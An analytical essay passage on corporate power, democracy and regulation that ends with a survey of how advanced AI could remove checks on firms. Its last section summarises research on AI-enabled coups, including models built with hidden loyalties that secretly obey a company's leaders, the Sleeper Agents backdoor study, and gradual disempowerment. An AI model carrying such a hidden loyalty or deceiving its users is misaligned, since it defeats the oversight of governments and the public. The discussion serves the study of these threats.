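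### Does the chance to leave remove domination?

The right to emigrate does not by itself make citizens of a dictatorship free, but a right to leave might protect people better from a firm, because most can change jobs or shops more easily than countries. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett rely on regulation and an effective right of exit to protect workers, according to *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*. Some republicans go further and want the state to promote competition and help people leave, instead of giving workers a say in management.

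Exit protects workers much better against the whims of a particular boss than against terms that every employer imposes. A manager who humiliates his staff will lose them if similar jobs are available elsewhere. But a worker who resigns because her employer reads her email gains nothing if the next employer reads it too. Anderson observes that most people who leave one workplace dictatorship have to enter another.

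Similarity among providers does not prove that anyone is abusing power. Competing employers may all adopt a practice because any firm without it would go bankrupt. An advocate of exit can then say that the practice reflects no one's will and so cannot be domination. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that employers' power is still arbitrary, because market pressure forces them to seek profit even where that harms their workers, and that this remains true where workers have many employers to choose from and an income without working. The disagreement is partly about what "arbitrary" means. Competition reduces arbitrary power if the term means power that its holder can use at will, but may increase it if the term means any power that fails to serve the people under it.

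Hamilton argues that people who dislike an online platform cannot escape its influence just by deleting their accounts. He says Google gathers data through email and document storage, so avoiding its targeted advertising would mean almost giving up the internet, even for work. He adds that people who do leave must still live under the politicians everyone else elects, and a platform may have influenced those voters. This second argument is stronger because even with more competition, no one could opt out of an election result, though Hamilton concedes that it also applies to newspapers and television.

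Gevurtz combines these points into a test. Corporate power is compatible with democracy if the people it affects have a vote inside the company, if they can realistically avoid the company, or if an elected government can step in when they can do neither. He observes that few people call California, which is rich and powerful, a threat to American democracy, because Californians elect its government. People who live downwind of a factory usually have neither a vote in the company nor a way to avoid its smoke, so they depend on the government. Gevurtz compares factory owners who buy influence to stop the government from acting to thieves who spend their loot on lobbying for a smaller police force. If the owners can buy enough influence to succeed, the neighbours have no protection left.

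### How firms could share control

Germany has the best-known system of worker representation. A German company's supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives and approves major decisions. In firms with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger firms they elect half, but the chair, who usually represents shareholders, can break a tie. Workers in any establishment with at least five employees may also elect a works council, which shares decisions about matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissals. In the United States, one Senate bill would have given workers at larger corporations a third of the board seats, and another would have given them 40%.

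A stakeholder board would go further and add members for customers, suppliers or local residents. It is hard to decide who should choose them. A company has a list of its employees, who can hold an election at work, but a platform's users may live in a hundred countries and have little in common. If executives picked the users' representative, she would owe her seat to the people she was supposed to check.

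Under public ownership, voters choose the government, which appoints the company's board. This gives even citizens who never deal with the company some control over it, but the control is indirect. A voter who dislikes how the state railway treats its passengers must use the same vote to judge the railway, the schools and everything else the government does. Local ownership can make control more direct, as when a town owns its water company.

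Fuerstein prefers forums in which citizens question businesses and experts before forming a view. One model is deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a group of citizens discusses a public issue in a carefully designed setting. Fuerstein also cites Switzerland's Publiforums, where ordinary people discuss technical policy with specialists. An assembly could ask which diseases deserve more research and propose a rule for the whole industry, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for complying. Companies would have to stop automatically opposing such rules. An oil company that took the idea seriously would support a petrol tax that its competitors also had to pay. But an assembly that can only make recommendations does not hold anyone to account in Bovens's sense, and a company can take part without changing what it does.

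### The evidence on worker seats

A German reform of 1994 created something close to an experiment. Until then, every stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board, however few people it employed. The reform kept this rule permanently for existing companies but exempted those incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared companies incorporated in the two years before that date with those incorporated in the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

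Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages. Companies that had them paid an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% more after adjusting for differences between their workers, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. Workers' share of income did not rise, and inequality within firms did not change. The companies did not invest less. They had, if anything, more fixed capital, and their value added per worker was 2% to 8% higher.

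These results contradict the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with a share of control would consume the firm's assets, so that investors would stop supplying capital. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports no such damage in other countries either. In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, which raised wages slightly and labour productivity by more. A study of large French firms after a 2015 reform found similar results, although French labour relations are more hostile. Comparisons of 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019 found no significant change in wage or economic growth after such reforms, but these estimates are much less precise.

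Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are limited because workers nearly always hold a minority of the votes. Many European firms also consulted their staff before any law required it, and unions already bargained over pay for whole industries. Stronger rights may do more. In 1951 Germany gave workers equal representation in large coal, steel and mining companies. An early study that Jäger and colleagues cite estimated the effect on wages there at 6%, though it relied on industry averages.

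Modest worker representation appears safe, but nobody has shown that it restrains powerful firms. Most companies in the 1994 comparison had fewer than 500 employees. The research measured wages and investment, which reveal little about whether workers feel less at the mercy of their managers. It did not examine lobbying or the treatment of customers. Worker directors may share the shareholders' interest in a subsidy or a weak pollution rule, since either could protect jobs.

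### Hansmann's objection

Hansmann's warning about sharing control among groups with different interests applies most strongly to stakeholder boards. Suppose such a board considers closing a factory. Its workers object, while workers elsewhere may welcome savings that protect their own jobs. Customers want lower prices, and the town wants to keep its largest taxpayer. The managers can defend almost any decision by saying it served one of these groups, so they may end up answering to none. Fuerstein concedes a similar problem in nationalised industries, where pursuing public goals alongside profit often left managers' aims unclear and encouraged incompetence and abuse.

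The German evidence is only a partial answer. Investment did not suffer. Votes on supervisory boards are often unanimous, according to accounts that Jäger and colleagues describe as anecdotal. But those boards represent only workers and shareholders, and the shareholders win if the two disagree. Nobody has run a comparable test of a large company whose workers, customers and neighbours could together outvote the investors.

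Defenders of stakeholder boards can also point out that shareholders' common interest in profit does not always lead to good decisions. Gevurtz gives the example of a company close to bankruptcy, whose shareholders have little left to lose. They may favour a reckless investment that would make them rich if it succeeded and leave creditors with the loss if it failed. He also observes that elected boards began in medieval guilds as a way to obtain members' consent, long before anyone justified them by efficiency. Democratic governments have high agency costs too, because voters disagree and monitor their representatives poorly, yet few people would limit the vote to citizens with similar interests. Higher agency costs are more acceptable when a company has more power, so the case for a stakeholder board is stronger for a dominant platform than for a furniture maker.

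### Applying the argument to AI companies

Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already dominate people, both as individuals and as political communities. Before an important election in Turkey, X restricted some content at the government's request, and the public had no say in it. In the United States, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton thinks the decision may have been reasonable, but a private company had in effect removed a candidate from the ballot.

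Hamilton would require platforms to explain their recommendations and let users override them. He also wants public bodies, some above the national level, where people could challenge what an algorithm had done. His case is more convincing about decisions like OpenAI's than about influence in general. Some recent research he cites casts doubt on the fear that recommendation algorithms radicalise people. He answers that the power to influence people is objectionable even if nobody uses it. But showing people an article does not interfere with their choices the way cutting off their access does. Hidden manipulation falls somewhere between the two, so it matters whether users can find out how a system selects what they see.

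In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose the larger change of treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They do not mean that AI systems are persons. They argue that these systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, so there may be no human decision-maker where laws assume one. As in Fuerstein's worry about markets, a harmful pattern may emerge that no executive intended.

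However, a company trains each of these systems, sells access to it and can usually withdraw it. If the law treated the system as a separate power, the company might be able to blame the system instead. That would worsen Bovens's problem of many hands, so it seems safer to keep the company responsible for what its system does.

Other proposals would give the public a stake in the companies. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested taxing large American companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares that would go into a fund for all adult citizens. Such a fund would spread the profits from AI, but citizens would gain control only if the fund could vote its shares. Public ownership can come with little control. In 2025, for example, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel but got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on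 most matters.

A stake with votes would be harder for a company to undo than a governance structure it had chosen itself. It would also give the government conflicting roles as owner and regulator. A treasury that owned a fifth of an AI developer would lose money whenever a regulator delayed one of the developer's models, and ministers could press the company to favour them in what its models tell the public. An independent fund with elected or randomly chosen trustees might avoid some of these conflicts, but the trustees would face Hansmann's problem on a national scale.

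## The case that markets restrain large firms and that states are the greater danger

People who trust markets more than governments would be alarmed if a treasury owned part of an AI company. They think competition leaves executives less freedom than critics suppose. They also think officials are more dangerous than executives, because a state can tax and imprison people who never agreed to deal with it. Many add that rules meant to restrain large companies usually protect them from smaller competitors.

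### The theory of the powerless firm

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority over workers. They argued that an employer who dislikes someone's work can only dismiss or sue that person, just as a shopper who dislikes a grocer's food can shop elsewhere, or sue if the grocer broke an agreement. On this view, telling a secretary to type a letter instead of filing a document is like asking the grocer for tuna instead of bread.

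In their account, bosses exist because teamwork is hard to measure. If two people load heavy boxes onto a truck together, nobody can tell from the full truck how hard each worked, so each is tempted to slack. Both can earn more if someone watches them, and the watcher will do it well if she keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. The owner of a firm is this watcher. Other firms can hire away her workers if she treats them badly and win her customers if she charges too much.

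In a large company the managers spend other people's money, and a shareholder with a few hundred shares has little reason to watch them. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that the threat of a takeover restrains managers. Suppose bad management has reduced the price of a company's shares from $100 to $60. An outsider can offer the shareholders $75, replace the managers and make $25 a share if the price recovers to $100. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have to keep the price high even when no bidder has appeared.

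American states provided a test of this idea in the 1980s, when they passed laws that made takeovers harder. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2003 that companies protected by such laws paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and became less productive. Manne was right that the threat of a takeover restrains managers, who evidently had some discretion once it receded. That threat hardly exists at some of the largest companies. The founders of Alphabet and Meta, for example, hold shares with extra votes, so nobody can buy control without their consent.

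Alchian and Demsetz's comparison also depends on both sides being able to leave without losing much when they disagree about something their contract does not cover. Every contract has such gaps, since nobody can list everything an employer might ask for over ten years. A worker who has moved her family to a company town, or learned skills that only one employer uses, loses far more by leaving than a grocer loses when one shopper goes elsewhere. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that whoever owns the assets decides what the contract left open. The owner of a factory can therefore exert pressure that a shopper cannot. This matters for politics too because, as Zingales observes, a firm with no power over its own staff could hardly have power over the rules it operates under.

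Manne's mechanism discourages managers from wasting the owners' money, but it can also push companies into politics, because a bidder cares about profits whatever their source. If $1 million of lobbying would win a company a $50 million subsidy, a chief executive who declined on principle would lower the share price and invite a takeover.

### The defence of big business

Other defenders concede that large companies have some power but think their benefits are worth it. Atkinson and Lind (2018), in *Is Big Business Really That Bad?*, note that 60% of Americans had a favourable opinion of large businesses in a 1950 poll, whereas only 21% expressed much confidence in them in 2017. Atkinson and Lind believe public hostility has led politicians to handicap the most productive part of the economy to help small firms.

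Robert Atkinson told Chief Executive, a business magazine, that large American companies on average pay higher wages, offer better benefits, injure and lay off fewer workers, export more and are more productive. CNNMoney's *The case for big business in America* (2018) reports that by some measures they also comply better with environmental and workplace laws. A large company can spread the cost of a laboratory or a safety department over more sales, and high profits can pay for research.

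The Federal Reserve economist Ryan Decker agreed with part of this in *Big is Beautiful*, his review of Atkinson and Lind's book (Decker 2019). He accepted that larger firms are on average more productive and that most small businesses never grow or innovate. He also thought the evidence that concentration harms consumers had become less convincing. In one prominent study, the gap between prices and costs had risen most in the sectors where concentration had risen least.

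But Decker mainly objects that Atkinson and Lind compare small firms with large ones and neglect young ones. Once researchers account for a firm's age, its size does not predict how fast it will add jobs. Young firms create a disproportionate share of new jobs, and a few become the next Microsoft or Google. Nobody can reliably pick those few in advance, so a policy that burdens small firms will also keep some of them from growing. Fewer high-tech firms have started up in America since 2000, and the decline could worsen if, as Atkinson and Lind propose, the government ended exemptions for small firms and subsidised large companies that compete with foreign state-backed ones.

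Decker also points out an inconsistency in their argument. They say concentration is harmless because it has not raised large firms' profit rates, but they also praise large firms for using higher profits to fund innovation. Good wages also would not satisfy people who object to domination itself.

### Private wealth as a check on government

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissenters are safer when wealth is in private hands. A radical who wants to start a magazine needs to persuade only a few rich people to pay for it. If the state owned everything, she would have to persuade the officials she wanted to criticise.

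Ducci and Miller, two legal scholars, try to make this argument more precise in a preliminary draft, *Competition and Political Power* (2024). They begin with a model of elections that Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and each votes for the candidate whose proposal is closest to their own. A candidate who proposes 20%, the median, will beat anyone who proposes a higher or lower rate. Two candidates who care only about winning will therefore both propose 20%, so the voters determine the policy.

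Someone could spoil this result by keeping a candidate off the ballot, cutting off campaign money or hiding the candidates' proposals. Ducci and Miller therefore call a political system competitive if no small group can block access to something people need in order to take part. By this definition, rich individuals often make politics more competitive. Michael Bloomberg spent over $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign, and Tom Steyer spent $341 million on his. Their money let them compete without silencing anyone else, and neither came close to the nomination.

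A second model concerns how much power the rich take from everyone else. Imagine 100 people who vote in random order, where the person whose votes complete a majority decides the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index measures each person's power as the share of possible orders in which he or she is the decider. If everyone has one vote, each person's power is 1%. If one person is so rich that his influence equals 80 votes, a majority is 90 of 179 votes, and he decides the outcome whenever he votes from 11th to 90th. His power is then 80%, and each of the others has about 0.2%.

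If a second person also becomes rich enough to have 80 votes, each rich person's power falls to about 25%, and everyone else's rises to about 0.5%. The society has become more unequal, but ordinary people have two and a half times as much power as before. They still have only half of what they would have if everyone were equal.

This result depends on the two rich people acting independently. Together they have 160 of the 258 votes, so if they always agreed, nobody else would have any power. One rich person with 80 votes out of 179 could not shut everyone else out alone. Large companies, similarly, check one another only on questions where their interests differ. Ducci and Miller give the example of privacy law. Google and Facebook make money from personal data, while Apple uses privacy as a selling point, so they want different laws. However, all three would probably welcome a cut in corporate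 tax.

Ducci and Miller's definition of a healthy democracy is also narrow. A company that bribed legislators for a new subsidy every year would harm the economy, but by that definition the system would remain competitive as long as the company's opponents could run for office and speak. Ducci and Miller accept this and leave such harms aside, but people who share Rector's concern about laws that serve donors would not.

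### How politicians can capture firms

The *Washington Post* shows how private wealth can check a government and how a government can press back. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the newspaper for $250 million in 2013 and funded it while it lost money. It criticised President Trump, who allegedly had a large Pentagon contract steered away from Amazon. Bezos could afford an independent newspaper because of Amazon, but Amazon also gave a president something to threaten. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing Trump's opponent, though he denied that his business interests had influenced him.

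Ducci and Miller think politicians are more likely to control companies than the reverse. They imagine a city with 3,000 taxis, owned by either three large companies or 3,000 independent drivers. The drivers want higher fares and no new competitors, while the politicians want campaign posters on the taxis. A politician could have the police harass anyone who refused to display one.

The model has two main assumptions. First, political power grows faster than size, so a company *a* times as large has more than *a* times the power (*p(ax) > a·p(x)*). Second, the cost of capturing a company grows more slowly than its size (*c(ax) < a·c(x)*). The head of a company with 1,000 taxis has better lawyers than a lone driver, but not 1,000 times better. If it cost a politician $100 to intimidate one driver and $20,000 to intimidate the head of such a company, capturing a trade of 3,000 taxis would cost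 $300,000 with independent drivers but only $60,000 with three companies.

The small firms can make up for their political weakness by forming a trade association. If it works perfectly, they have the same combined power, *p(3000x)*, as the three companies. But in the model a politician cannot use the association to threaten its members and has to capture them one by one. Concentration therefore makes the industry easier to capture without changing its influence.

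Ducci and Miller call their assumptions ad hoc, and those about the perfect association and the cost of capture are both open to doubt. Members may let others pay for the association's lobbying, as Olson predicted. A politician might also be able to threaten the association's leaders or make membership compulsory.

### German industry and the Nazis

Most historians reject the argument, long made by antimonopoly writers, that monopolies brought Hitler to power. *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) collects their evidence that membership dues and admission fees provided most of the Nazi Party's money. Most industrial leaders preferred the conservative parties and supported Paul von Hindenburg against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. The Nazi programme of 1920 had promised to nationalise trusts and favour small businesses.

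The money came after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 20 February, according to a summary in German History in Documents and Images, he met a group of industrialists and promised them political stability, an end to the Communist threat and profitable rearmament. After he left, Hermann Göring told them that the party had run out of money and that the coming election would be the last for the foreseeable future. The industrialists were then asked for 3 million reichsmarks. The historian Thomas Childers, whom Stapp quotes, considered this closer to extortion than enthusiastic support.

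So far the story fits the theory that politicians capture firms. But Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, argues that the structure of German industry helped Hitler consolidate his power regardless of what the industrialists wanted. Germany had few restrictions on cartels, which are agreements between companies to fix prices or share out a market, and its courts enforced these agreements. By one historian's estimate, the number of cartels rose from 4 in 1865 to 2,100 in 1930. In some industries, companies merged into near-monopolies, such as the chemical company I.G. Farben.

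A decree of July 1933 allowed the economics minister to force firms into cartels. Another in 1936 made the cartels part of the state's administration, with registers that helped officials monitor businesses. The head of Farben became National Deputy for Chemicals while still running the company. Krupp, the arms maker, dismissed workers who refused to give the Nazi salute. Crane argues that a regime facing thousands of independent competitors would have found it harder to make such bargains, because it could not easily have promised each one lasting monopoly profits.

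Many of the cartels consisted of small and medium-sized firms, and Crane blames the habit of collusion more than firm size. This complicates Ducci and Miller's argument, because the Nazis used associations of small firms for control. It also complicates the case for breaking up every large company. Crane concludes in *Fascism and Monopoly* that modern antitrust law would already forbid most of the conduct that concentrated German industry, so preventing a repeat may not require much stricter enforcement.

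Studying a single country cannot establish how much concentration mattered compared with war, economic depression and antisemitism. Stapp cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests adding Russia, China, Cuba and Cambodia to the comparison and doubts that industrial concentration would then explain much. Stapp also warns that wide antitrust powers could help an authoritarian government. In 2016 Trump promised to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned the news channel CNN, and his Justice Department later sued to stop it.

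Ducci and Miller share this worry but still suggest a limit on corporate size. They would forbid any merger that would give a company more than 1% of all assets in the United States, and let private parties enforce the ban in court so that officials would have no discretion to exploit. Although their theory begins with distrust of government, their remedy is close to the old state limits on corporate size that Brandeis admired.

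The counterweight argument has a further weakness, because a dominant company and a government may prefer to cooperate, and a company that owes its position to a government has little reason to resist it. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya make this case in *The Understated Relationship Between Market Dominance and Political Influence* (Competition Policy International), using a model in which a policymaker can favour one company over its competitors and the two can develop a symbiotic relationship. They mention baby formula in the United States, where states signed exclusive contracts with a single supplier each, and the resulting concentration contributed to a shortage.

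### Does regulation protect the companies it regulates?

George Stigler, a Chicago School economist, argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He treated regulation as a product that companies buy from politicians with votes and money. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, though scholars now associate it with him.

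An industry may prefer a limit on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. Stigler's examples included American airlines, whose regulator had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. He also examined state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their business, while farmers wanted high ones. As he predicted, states where more farmers owned trucks tended to have higher limits.

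These examples show that industries sometimes get the rules they want, but not that they usually do. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Congress freed airlines from most economic regulation in 1978 and truckers in 1980, although most of the companies involved opposed it. If these companies had controlled their regulators as firmly as Stigler suggested, they should have been able to prevent deregulation.

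Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, defends a milder version in which a rule can benefit the public and still favour large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives his example of American drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. A rule that cost every bank $10 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a bank with revenue of $1 billion, but half from one with $20 million. Peltzman thinks the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law drove out many small banks in this way, although their numbers had been falling since the 1980s.

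Critics of AI regulation make the same argument. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally that people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that favour established companies. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules that pass, because they are well organised and the public is not. He adds that lawmakers cannot predict how the technology will develop, and that agencies come to rely on informal guidance, for which they are less accountable, because rules are so hard to revise.

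He would rather rely on general laws about fraud, contracts and injury, which apply to every company. A firm that cheats its customers with an AI model has still committed fraud, and no industry can easily write general laws for itself. But courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm, and only if that person can prove it and afford to sue. A small AI company might also cause more damage than it could ever pay for. General laws also leave the danger of official discretion, since a government can use existing powers selectively. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026).

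Lawmakers can exempt small firms, which is the best answer to the argument about incumbents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a rule makes growth more expensive for companies near the threshold, but start-ups don't face the same compliance costs as Google. A large company's support for a rule also doesn't prove capture, because the company may want a good rule that binds its competitors too, like the oil company in Fuerstein's example that supports a petrol tax.

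### Which claims evidence can settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can check. They can compare wages and productivity across firms of different sizes and ages, see whether fewer companies enter an industry after a new rule, and test whether mergers increase lobbying. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti conclude in *Political Power and Market Power* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) that firms become better able to shape policy as they consolidate, whereas McCarty and Shahshahani found no sign that concentrated lobbying follows concentrated markets. Such tests have to take into account that companies spend surprisingly little on politics.

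Researchers could test Ducci and Miller's assumption about capture by finding episodes in which a government put the same pressure on an industry's large and small firms, and recording which gave in. This would be difficult because firms that comply quietly would rarely appear in the records. The claim that concentration helps dictators is even harder to test, since few democracies with modern industries have collapsed and each did so under many pressures at once.

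Evidence cannot settle how to weigh the danger from companies against the danger from the state. Someone who thinks officials will abuse any power they receive may accept a good deal of corporate domination rather than give them more, even after agreeing with an opponent about every statistic.

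## The case that AI removes the checks large firms now face

Both sides of that argument assume that executives and officials will keep needing other people to carry out their orders. Some researchers think advanced AI could end that need. Companies would then escape several of the checks they face today, and so might the governments that are supposed to restrain them.

### Why leaders need other people

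In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and rules because other people lend him theirs. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal can matter even when someone else obeys. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than comply. Robert Bork, the antitrust scholar, was next in line and carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

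Companies depend on cooperation too. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run it, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. Any of them can refuse an order, leak a document, strike or quit. But staff do not always use this power to make a company more accountable. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board was supposed to oversee him, but it gave in to the employees' demand.

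A large workforce makes secrets hard to keep, even if almost everyone is loyal. Suppose a company plans something scandalous, and each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If the plan needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about one in 23,000. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with ten it is 90%. AI could therefore weaken this check long before it replaced everyone, by reducing the number of people who have to know.

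In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar explained why she expects AI to go further. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and beyond a certain size an organisation becomes hard to coordinate. Someone with enough computing power could instead make more copies of an AI worker, which would do tasks most people would refuse.

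If everyone could hire AI workers on equal terms, nobody would gain an advantage. Hadshar expects the terms to be unequal because rich people and companies can pay for more computing power, and developers can keep their best models for themselves. A developer that used AI to do its research might also improve its models faster than its rivals. Competition among several developers would narrow these gaps, though it could bring its own dangers.

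### Using AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could take over even an established democracy. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company might build systems that appear to serve customers but are secretly loyal to those leaders. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

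In the secret-loyalty version, a chief executive has the company's current AI insert a hidden loyalty into the next model, which passes it on to its successor. The company gets so far ahead of its competitors that the government buys its models for the army and the civil service. When the executive chooses, those systems ignore some orders and follow others. Not all of them would have to take part. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

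Developers can already train simple hidden behaviours into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A hidden loyalty would be far more complicated, because it would have to survive several generations of models, pass military testing and recognise the right moment to act. The plot would also fail if the company lost its lead or the army bought from several suppliers.

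Outside auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, and developers could train models to refuse illegal orders. This training might replace some of the restraint human staff now provide, but the developer would decide what the model refused. Hadshar also told Qureshi that audits could weaken companies as a check on government, because a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its systems if a president abused them. People who fear the state more than business would take that drawback seriously. But a company that could secretly disable a government's systems would have the power over an elected government that the audits are meant to prevent.

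### The intelligence curse

A company or government could also stop serving people once it no longer profited from them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce profits and taxes, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for instance by voting. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because programmers were scarce. Drago and Laine expect that if AI did the work more cheaply, these organisations would invest in AI instead of in people.

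A company replacing its staff with AI would first stop hiring juniors, because AI can do the simplest tasks. As models improved, it would dismiss the juniors it already had, perhaps during a recession, and then its middle managers. Eventually its board might conclude that AI could run the company better than the executives, though Drago and Laine call this last stage speculative. The law would have to change before AI could replace the board as well, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated and directors must be human.

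Drago and Laine base their prediction about governments on the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their people. A government funded by oil has less need of productive taxpayers. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If the share of revenue from taxes on AI companies rose towards the Saudi level, the curse would be taking hold.

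But countries with similar resource wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers felt. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, has saved over $300,000 for each citizen. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011).

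This evidence suggests that a government may keep serving people it doesn't need, as long as they can still remove or frighten it. The intelligence curse therefore depends on AI weakening votes and protests as well as lowering wages. Drago and Laine think AI would do both, because it could replace the soldiers and officials that every oil state has had to employ.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any plot or sudden leap in AI capabilities. People now steer the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or vote for a new law. They also steer it without trying, because the economy depends on their work and spending. American workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so most businesses have to attract workers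 and please consumers.

If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would shrink. A company with such a bad reputation that no good engineer would join it could use AI engineers. A union would have little leverage if AI could replace its members, and people without wages would have less money to withhold from companies they disliked. Companies that profited from the change would use their new wealth to win over politicians and the public. This resembles Zingales's Medici circle, except that no family has to be in charge. A company that required a person to approve every decision would be slower than its competitors, which would put pressure on even its executives to hand control to AI.

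Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

The argument relies on the theory that governments extended the vote and built schools because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. But political rights can outlast the need that produced them. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War, and did not take it away when conscription ended in the 1960s. This example is only mildly reassuring, because Britain still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

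Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower anyone. People keep meaningful control as long as they can revise the arrangement or replace the system. A firm that lets AI manage its warehouses can still take the job back if some employees remember how to run a warehouse. If it dismissed them all ten years ago, it may have little ability to take the job back, even though it still has the right.

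### Elections that stop mattering

Hadshar's more recent work combines these ideas. She still fears coups, but thinks power could also become concentrated through a mixture of smaller power grabs, enormous wealth and public confusion about what is happening. In the scenario she gave Qureshi, Americans still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that built them. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over government payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

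Her article for 80,000 Hours imagines how a company might reach that position. A fictional developer called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger are told that it serves the national interest.

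Apex uses almost every kind of power a company can have. It provides services the government depends on, influences laws from inside the council, and controls what officials and voters know. None of this requires cancelling an election, which makes the scenario hard to test. A government that followed sound advice from a supplier would look much the same from outside. An independent adviser with an equally good model could tell the difference, which is why Hadshar wants legislatures and auditors to have access to the best AI.

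### Does anyone have to intend it?

A coup requires someone who wants to seize power, but the intelligence curse requires only self-interest. An official who cuts the schools budget to pay for data centres may mean no harm, and may believe the country would otherwise fall behind. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a winner, because even the people at the top may lose control. Hadshar's scenario could arise with or without a plot, but when Qureshi pressed her, she said deliberate scheming by powerful people was both more worrying and more likely.

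The definitions differ in other ways too. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs require that AI give power to one actor or a small group, that this power severely disempower most people, and that the result become impossible to contest or reverse. Their definition excludes a world in which no human is in charge. It also excludes a company that could ignore everyone's wishes but has chosen not to, although on Pettit's view such a company would already dominate people.

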